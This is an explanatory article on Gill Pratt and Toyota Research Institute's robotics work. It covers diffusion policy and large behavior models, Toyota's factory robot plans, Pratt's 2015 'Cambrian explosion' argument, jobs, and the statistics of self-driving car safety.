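4. The software adjusts the network to reduce the error.

In symbols, training minimizes the average of

$$\left\|\varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta\left(O,\ \sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\,A+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\,\varepsilon,\ k\right)\right\|^2$$

where $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate and $\bar\alpha_k$ sets how much of the original action sequence remains at noise level $k$.

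To choose a movement, the robot starts with a random sequence of actions. The network uses the current camera images to estimate the noise in the sequence, and the software removes a little of it. After many repetitions, a usable movement remains. The robot carries out the first part, looks again and generates a new sequence, so it can react if something has moved.

This is more complicated than training a network to predict the right action directly, but it avoids a common failure. If a cup stands between the hand and its target, and half of the demonstrations pass it on the left and half on the right, a network that learns to minimize its average error may steer down the middle and hit the cup. Diffusion policy can produce either good path, and the random starting point helps determine which.

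In September 2023 TRI announced that it had taught robots more than 60 skills this way, including pouring liquids and using tools. Its researchers added each skill by recording new demonstrations, without writing new code. Pratt later said in Toyota Research Institute's *Toyota joins race for humanoid robot workers* that "we don't do any hand coding" of how the robot should treat its different sensors.

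TRI has also built robots with unusual bodies. Toyota Research Institute's *AI-Empowered Robots Are Learning to Build Cars in Efficiency Push* describes Punyo, a humanoid with fabric-covered air bladders over its hard edges, and a grocery-picking robot that resembles a shopping cart with arms. Punyo's padding makes contact gentler, as do the springs in Pratt's actuators.

### One model for many tasks

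At first, each skill had its own network, and nothing learned for one skill carried over to the others. A large behavior model (LBM) is a single network trained on many tasks, in the hope that learning to grasp a mug, for example, will also help with grasping a bottle. TRI's version works much like diffusion policy. It takes in a written instruction, the positions of the robot's joints, and images from cameras on the wrists and around the robot, and produces 1.6 seconds of movement at a time.

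TRI tested whether the shared training helps in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). Its researchers trained the model on nearly 1,700 hours of data:

| Source of data | Hours (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Public collection of data from other robots | 1,150 |
| TRI's own two-armed robots under teleoperation | 468 |
| Simulated robots under teleoperation | 45 |
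| People using handheld grippers, without a robot | 32 |

They then fine-tuned the model, training it further on one task at a time. For comparison, they trained other networks from scratch on demonstrations of the same task. The tasks included setting a breakfast table and slicing an apple.

The evaluation consisted of about 1,800 attempts on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. The attempts on real robots were in random order, and the person running the test did not know which network was controlling the robot. Each network typically attempted a task 50 times on a real robot and 200 times in simulation.

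Those numbers matter because robots are inconsistent. If a robot's true success rate is $p$ and it makes $n$ attempts, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$$

For a robot that succeeds half the time, the 95% margin of error on its measured success rate is about 31 percentage points either way after 10 attempts, 14 after 50 and 7 after 200. Robotics papers often rely on only 10 or 20 attempts, so many of the improvements they report could be due to chance.

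Overall, the fine-tuned LBM outperformed the networks trained from scratch and handled changed conditions better. It needed only a fifth to a third as much data to learn a new task equally well. Performance rose steadily as the researchers added training data. Without fine-tuning, the results were mixed, partly because the model did not always follow the written instruction.

The study is good evidence that shared training helps. The researchers tested TRI's model only against their own single-task networks, so the study does not show how the model compares with those of other companies.

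In the interview about hand coding, Pratt said that the AI handles situations unlike those in its training by combining parts of the skills it has learned. But in Toyota Research Institute's *Behind the Threat to Tesla’s Optimus Robot From Toyota and Boston Dynamics*, he called combining skills in this way "the next challenge." The 2025 results fit the second statement better, because the LBM learned new tasks faster but people still had to demonstrate them.

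### Atlas and Boston Dynamics

In October 2024 TRI agreed to work with Boston Dynamics, Raibert's old company, which Toyota's competitor Hyundai now owns. According to Toyota Research Institute's *Toyota Joins With Hyundai's Boston Dynamics on AI-Powered Robots*, TRI contributes its large behavior models and Boston Dynamics contributes its electric Atlas, a successor to the robot DARPA supplied in 2013.

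The partners showed their first major result in August 2025. Atlas took robot parts from a cart, folded some of them and put them away on shelves and in a bin. A single network controlled the whole body, whereas engineers usually control walking and balance separately from the arms. The network learned from demonstrations by an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset. When a part fell or a researcher closed the lid of a box, Atlas adjusted and continued.

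The robot could also do some tasks 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the person who had demonstrated them, because the software could play back the learned movements faster. This was a demonstration rather than a controlled trial, so it provides little evidence of how often Atlas would succeed over a full day's work.

### Toyota's factory robots

TRI is directly involved in Toyota's Global AI Accelerator (GAIA), which includes developing robots that run on large behavior models. Pratt has spoken publicly about this robotics work.

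The Toyota Research Institute's part in Toyota's largest robot plan is much less clear. In September 2026 Toyota said it would start deploying 400,000 robots in 2028. Headlines such as *Toyota to deploy humanoid robots at its global plants from 2028* (Youd, 2026) emphasized the humanoids, but the total also includes other kinds of robots and replacements for existing equipment, according to The Village Україна's *Toyota планує залучити 400 тисяч роботів для роботи на своїх заводах* (2026). Toyota has not disclosed how many will be humanoids (Blake, 2026, *Toyota Robot Rollout Targets 400,000 Units by 2028*). For comparison, factories worldwide installed about 542,000 industrial robots in 2024.

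Toyota plans to put 150,000 of the robots in its own plants and the other 250,000 in plants of its group companies, according to 李 in *丰田计划在制造业务中部署40万台机器人，助力生产自动化*. Toyota and those companies plan to spend about 1 trillion yen ($6.4 billion) a year from 2028 on renovating and rebuilding factories in general.

The humanoid in the plan is ELEY, a 50-kilogram robot on wheels with two-fingered hands. Workers put on attachments shaped like its fingers and repeat a task while the robot learns from what it sees. ELEY learned to fold T-shirts almost perfectly after about 1,500 repetitions over two weeks. Toyota wants its factories to share the skills their robots learn.

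The method resembles TRI's work with handheld grippers, which also let people record demonstrations without operating a robot. However, 李 writes that Toyota developed the robots itself, and does not mention TRI. Nakajima again spoke for the company, saying the aim was for robots to work alongside people, not replace them. TRI may have influenced ELEY, but the resemblance alone doesn't establish that.

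TRI's research has also reached a Toyota factory through Walden Robotics, now run by Tedrake, who led TRI's work on large behavior models. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported in *成立半年融资3亿美元，这家工业通用机器人公司成新晋独角兽* (2026) that Walden split off from TRI in January 2026. Its chief technology officer, Ben Burchfiel, had co-led TRI's robot-learning team of more than 60 people. Walden's robots have worked in one of Toyota's North American plants since February, and they can load and unload car parts and clean machines.

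Walden has raised $300 million, with Toyota as one of the two lead investors (Popa, 2026, *Walden Robotics launches with $300M, and no legs*). Its robots have humanoid upper bodies on wheeled bases. Tedrake said people on the factory floor do not want robots with legs yet.

Toyota's Canadian subsidiary also plans to use humanoids at a plant in Woodstock, Ontario, according to Assembly Magazine. In November 2026 the parent company set up a division called Toyota Robotics, which will use factory data to bring robots into commercial use sooner (Chiang, 2026, *Toyota launches robotics unit, leveraging factory data*). Pratt's institute did much of the research behind Walden's robots, but Tedrake's company and Toyota's own divisions are now doing most of the work of putting robots into factories.

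## What does he say about the safety, limits and social effects of robots?

Pratt published his fullest argument about the future of robotics, *Is a Cambrian Explosion Coming for Robotics?*, in the summer of 2015, as he was leaving DARPA. Pratt (2015) argued that robots could soon go through something similar to the Cambrian explosion, a short period about half a billion years ago when animal life diversified very quickly. One theory is that vision set it off, because animals that could see were far better at hunting and finding mates.

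### Why robots might improve suddenly

Schmoller (2015) lists the eight trends behind the argument:

- faster computers
- better tools for designing and manufacturing mechanical parts
- better energy storage
- electronics that use less power
- faster and more widely available local wireless links
- a larger and faster internet
- more data storage worldwide
- more total computing power worldwide

Pratt expected two newer technologies, cloud robotics and deep learning, to turn these trends into explosive growth. In cloud robotics, robots share what they learn over the internet. Deep learning trains large neural networks on examples so that they can handle cases that weren't in their training data.

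Cloud robotics combined four ideas. The first was "memory-based autonomy," in which a robot searches a huge store of past experiences for one that matches its situation, so engineers don't have to write rules for every case. The second was that robots can share those experiences quickly. Kling, in *A robot Cambrian explosion*, quotes Pratt's estimate that people communicate at about 10 bits per second and robots at more than a billion, which is 100 million times faster. The other two were learning from imagination, such as practicing in simulation, and learning from people.

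Pratt gave Thielman the example of a household robot that finds an object it doesn't recognize. It asks the other robots, and if none of them can identify the object, it asks a person, who explains that it is a jar of oil and belongs next to the vinegar. Every robot then has that information.

Deep learning makes the shared memories more useful because it helps a robot apply them to a jar that looks slightly different. Better robots can do more jobs, so people buy more of them, and the larger fleet collects more experience. A thousand robots each working eight hours a day would record 8,000 hours of experience daily, nearly five times as much as TRI used to train its large behavior model.

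One reader commented on Kling's post that the idea sounded like "warmed over neural network machine learning." It did rely on those methods, but they turned out to be the ones that mattered. Another reader raised a harder problem, asking how a robot would know what had not worked unless a person told it. TRI largely avoids that problem by having people demonstrate each task. But this also weakens the cycle, because the supply of good data depends on how many hours people spend teaching, not just on the number of robots.

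### Has the explosion happened?

Pratt wrote that "exactly when an explosion in robotics capabilities will occur is not clear," Hsu reports in *What a Robot 'Cambrian Explosion' Means*. He gave no date that could be proved wrong, but readers can check whether the process he described has begun.

Robots have improved a great deal. Quanta Magazine's *Why do humanoid robots still struggle with the small stuff?* (2026) contrasts the halting Atlas that came second in 2015 with the current one, which can breakdance and move irregular objects between bins while a person interferes. Engineers used to write equations for each movement, but now they train a neural network in many simulations, which is close to what Pratt meant by learning from imagination.

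Progress on household tasks has also been fast. The roboticist Benjie Holson set a series of challenges for humanoids and expected the hardest to take a year or more. He told Scientific American that robots had completed almost all the challenges within three months, and he has since released a harder set.

There is less evidence of robots teaching one another. TRI trained its large behavior model partly on a public collection of other robots' data, but researchers assembled that collection, whereas Pratt imagined robots sharing their experience automatically as they worked. Stanford (2026) describes data as a particular difficulty for robotics, which has no supply comparable to the digital text used to train chatbots. In November 2026 Robohub reported that AI100, a long-running study of AI, had named embodied AI (AI that acts through a physical body) a grand challenge. Pratt picked the right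 technologies, but most of the growth in robot numbers that his cycle requires is still in companies' plans, including Toyota's for 2028.

### What would happen to jobs

Pratt accepted that robots could make many workers redundant in a short time. He compared the possible result to the music business, where a few stars earn enormous sums and almost everyone else earns little. Hsu describes three ways out that he suggested:

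1. People could sell goods and services that buyers value because a person made them, such as handmade objects and live music.
2. Everyone could own a robot and live on what it earns. Society would first need a plan for distributing this "robot capital."
3. Companies could pay people regularly for information about their personal preferences, which most people now give to advertisers for free.

Only the second could replace most wages, and it is more a political proposal than a technical one. The third is circular. Advertisers want to know people's preferences because they have money to spend, so the preferences of someone who has lost their income would be worth much less. Handmade goods also need customers with money.

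### How safe is safe enough?

Two years later, in a speech at the CES technology show, Pratt pointed out that human drivers had been involved in about 35,000 deaths on US roads the year before. He asked whether people would accept the same number of deaths a year from automated cars if these also reduced traffic and pollution. He then asked about cars twice as safe, which would still leave 17,500 deaths a year. Toyota Research Institute's *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2017 CES* (2017) gives the speech in full.

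Pratt thought people perhaps should accept the first offer but probably would not. He explained why to Ackerman in *Toyota's Gill Pratt on Self-Driving Cars and the Reality of Full Autonomy*. People can sympathize with a human driver who crashes because they can imagine making the same mistake, but they may not sympathize with a machine. He compared this to the fear of flying, which persists even though planes are much safer than cars. He did not name an acceptable death rate because he thought governments and the people affected should choose one.

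He was especially worried about cars that share the driving with a person. At Level 3 on the industry's scale of automation, the driver may read or text until the car alerts them to take over. A car traveling at 65 miles per hour covers about 100 feet every second, so to give 15 seconds' warning it must detect trouble about 1,500 feet ahead. At Level 2, the car does much of the driving, but the person must watch the road constantly. People are bad at staying alert this way. Norman Mackworth showed in 1948 that people watching a clock hand for occasional double jumps missed more of them as time went on.

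Better automation can leave drivers less prepared to take over. Pratt imagined a car that needs the driver's help once every 200,000 miles. Someone who replaces their car every 100,000 miles might go years without a warning and be completely unprepared when one came.

### Proving that a car is safe

Even if society chose a standard, it would be hard to show that a car met it. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a US research organization, worked out how hard in 2016. Suppose a car's true rate is $F$ deaths per mile. The chance that it drives $n$ miles without a death is $(1-F)^n$. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than $F$, testers need enough death-free miles to bring that chance down to 5%:

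$$n = \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-F)} \approx \frac{3}{F}$$

Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing that a self-driving car is as safe would take about 275 million death-free miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that a car is twice as safe, as in Pratt's second question, would take about 550 million death-free miles.

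Those are the best cases, since a single death during testing would mean more driving. To measure a death rate close to that of human drivers to within 20%, testers would need to observe about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove safety before cars went on sale. Pratt had already reached a similar view, calling for "trillion-mile reliability" in 2016, according to Toyota Research Institute's *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2016 CES* (2016), and he wanted simulations to concentrate on dangerous situations that cars rarely meet on the road.

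#### The cost of waiting

Waiting for better proof, or better cars, can also lead to more deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and David Groves compared introducing automated cars when they are slightly safer than people with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Waiting saved no lives in the long term under any of the conditions they tested, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths. Cars introduced early prevent some deaths immediately, and the experience they gain on the road helps to improve them.

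When Ackerman suggested using cars that were even 1% safer, Pratt agreed that this was right "from a rational point of view," but he was unsure how people would react. If a few widely reported deaths led governments to ban the cars, an early launch could also lead to more deaths. Driver assistance such as Guardian offers a way to save some lives before people agree on when to launch the cars.

#### Waymo's record

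Waymo now has enough miles for a much better test than anyone had in 2017. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares its crashes with an estimate of how many human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Reduction | Crashes avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 |
| Any injury | 82% | 841 |
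| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% | 87 |
| Injury to a cyclist | 86% | 56 |

The first row works out to about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. That gap is far too large to be luck, and much larger than the twofold improvement in Pratt's speech. If the same reduction applied to all US road deaths, which nobody has shown, his figure of 35,000 would fall to 1,750.

Waymo's total is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but it does not answer RAND's question. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, so the table does not show how many people died. RAND's human death rate also covers every kind of road, while Waymo's comparison excludes freeways. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars stay on urban roads mapped in advance.

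An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo crashed less often than human drivers. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) reports that Austin was the exception. Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there, so the city's result seems to depend on which crashes researchers count.

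### What he changed his mind about

In 2017 Pratt said nobody was close to Level 5 automation, in which a car can drive itself anywhere, at any time and in any weather. In an April 2026 interview with IEEE Spectrum, *Gill Pratt Says Humanoid Robots' Moment Is Finally Here*, he said automated driving had arrived, with humans as backup, and that the remaining questions were mainly about business.

The two statements are mostly consistent. Waymo's cars are Level 4, limited to certain places and conditions, and in 2017 Pratt predicted that several manufacturers would probably have such cars operating within a decade. He also correctly expected ride services to be a good first use for them.

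He changed his view more on human backup. In 2017 he doubted that a remote driver in a call center could rescue a car in trouble, because the connection might fail and people are "very bad at" understanding a sudden emergency, though he did not call the idea impossible. His objection is still strong if the helper has to take the controls within seconds, but much weaker if the car can stop safely and ask for advice, an arrangement similar to the supervised autonomy he had promoted in the Robotics Challenge.

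Pratt also doesn't think human drivers are terrible. In Ride AI's conference recording *Developing Intelligent Machines for a Human-Centric Future* (2025), he said Americans drive about 100 million miles for each traffic death. The figure for 2024 was closer to 83 million, which still supports his point. The death toll is high because Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year.

### Can today's AI reason?

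Pratt is more cautious about humanoid robots than about cars. He told IEEE Spectrum that people were overpromising what humanoids could do, even though their AI had improved greatly. He explains this with two terms popularized by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. System 1 is fast, reflexive pattern matching, as in catching a ball, while System 2 is slow reasoning that involves imagining and comparing different outcomes. In Pratt's view, current AI is System 1, and System 2 will require world models, which predict how an action will change the world.

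The difference is easy to write down. A System 1 robot goes directly from what it observes, $o$, to an action:

$$a=\pi(o)$$

A robot with a world model, $f$, can consider several possible actions, predict the result of each and choose the one with the highest value, $V$:

$$a^*=\arg\max_a V\left(f(o,a)\right)$$

TRI's large behavior model fits the first description well. It produces 1.6 seconds of movement at a time and can react to a slipping cup, but it doesn't compare different plans for cleaning a kitchen.

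Taken as a claim about AI in general, Pratt's view has become much less plausible in only a few months. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, an open problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus (OpenAI, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, October 2026). In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months. A long new proof requires trying approaches, noticing which ones fail and planning many steps ahead, which is System 2 thinking by any ordinary definition.

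ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to the kind of thinking Pratt had in mind, because a player has to work out how an unfamiliar environment behaves and then act in it. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that people could solve every environment while the leading models scored under 1%, so Pratt's view matched the evidence when he gave the interview. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79% on the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on that setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

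These results are about language models, but a robot also has to understand what its cameras see and get it right every time. Kelly and colleagues (November 2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and slightly different versions. Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with them than with text.

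Small error rates matter more for a robot than for a chatbot answering a question. If a robot gets each step of a task right 97% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will finish a 20-step task without a mistake only about 54% of the time. The results from Kelly and colleagues support Pratt's caution, but the team did not test robots, and it built its exam from questions that some model had already got wrong.

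Other researchers are trying to give robots the kind of foresight Pratt wants. The Kempner Institute's *A New Kind of AI Model Gives Robots a Visual Imagination* describes a model that learns from sensory patterns more than from language. Its developers still hope to add long-term planning and memory. Pratt's claim is no longer true of the best language models, but it still fits much robot control. A robot could use a language model to plan and a separate network to move, so progress in one may help the other sooner than he expected.

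Pratt has consistently talked about hype. At the 2025 conference he cited Amara's law, the observation that people overestimate technological change in the short term and underestimate it in the long term. He said driverless cars had followed that pattern, because the problem of predicting what pedestrians and other drivers would do took much longer to solve than companies had promised.

### Amplifying people or replacing them

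Pratt says Toyota automates to amplify human labor, not to replace it. He traces this aim to the company's early looms. A worker used to watch each loom for broken threads, but Toyota built looms that detected breaks themselves, so one worker could look after many machines. The company calls this *jidoka*, or automation with a human touch.

The loom is also the best example of the slogan's flaw, which is that a factory robot can amplify some workers while replacing others. If one worker can look after 20 looms instead of one, each worker produces far more, but the same amount of cloth needs only a twentieth as many workers. Whether jobs disappear depends on whether the company sells 20 times as much cloth or the other workers can find something else to do.

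Pratt says there are too few factory workers in the United States and elsewhere, and that repetitive work is hard on people's bodies and spirits. He wants factory workers to become teachers who show robots how to do a variety of jobs. That could make the work better, but he also envisions robots sharing what they learn. Once one person has taught one robot, every other robot can have the skill, which limits how many teachers a company needs. His 2015 article openly discussed redundancy and gives a more complete account of that risk than the slogan about workers becoming teachers.

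The goal is more convincing when the person being helped is also doing the task. Guardian leaves the driver in control, and a robot at home could help an older person keep cooking or cleaning. Pratt has said he doesn't want people to sit on the couch while a robot does everything. According to Toyota Research Institute's *TRI's CEO discusses How Robots Can Help Us Act and Feel Younger*, he sees a role for robots in both the physical and mental sides of aging.

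One of Pratt's more unusual ideas is a "care-receiving robot," which an older person would teach. Most robots for older people are designed to treat them as patients, but this one would give them something useful to do. What they taught it could spread to other robots, which Pratt compares to contributing to Wikipedia. The idea still needs evidence that people would enjoy the teaching and that the robot would not replace human company.

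### Catastrophic risk

In 2015, Pratt acknowledged growing concern about the effects of robotics and AI on society, but his article dealt with the economy. When Thielman asked him about weapons that year, he replied that advances in robotics apply to "all areas." Since then, he has talked mainly about crashes, misplaced trust and hype.

Pratt does not appear to have said publicly whether he thinks advanced AI could escape human control or threaten humanity's survival. In 2025 he called himself "very much a techno optimist," but he was talking about people teaching machines that then share the knowledge, not about these risks. He added that technology must help people live better lives.
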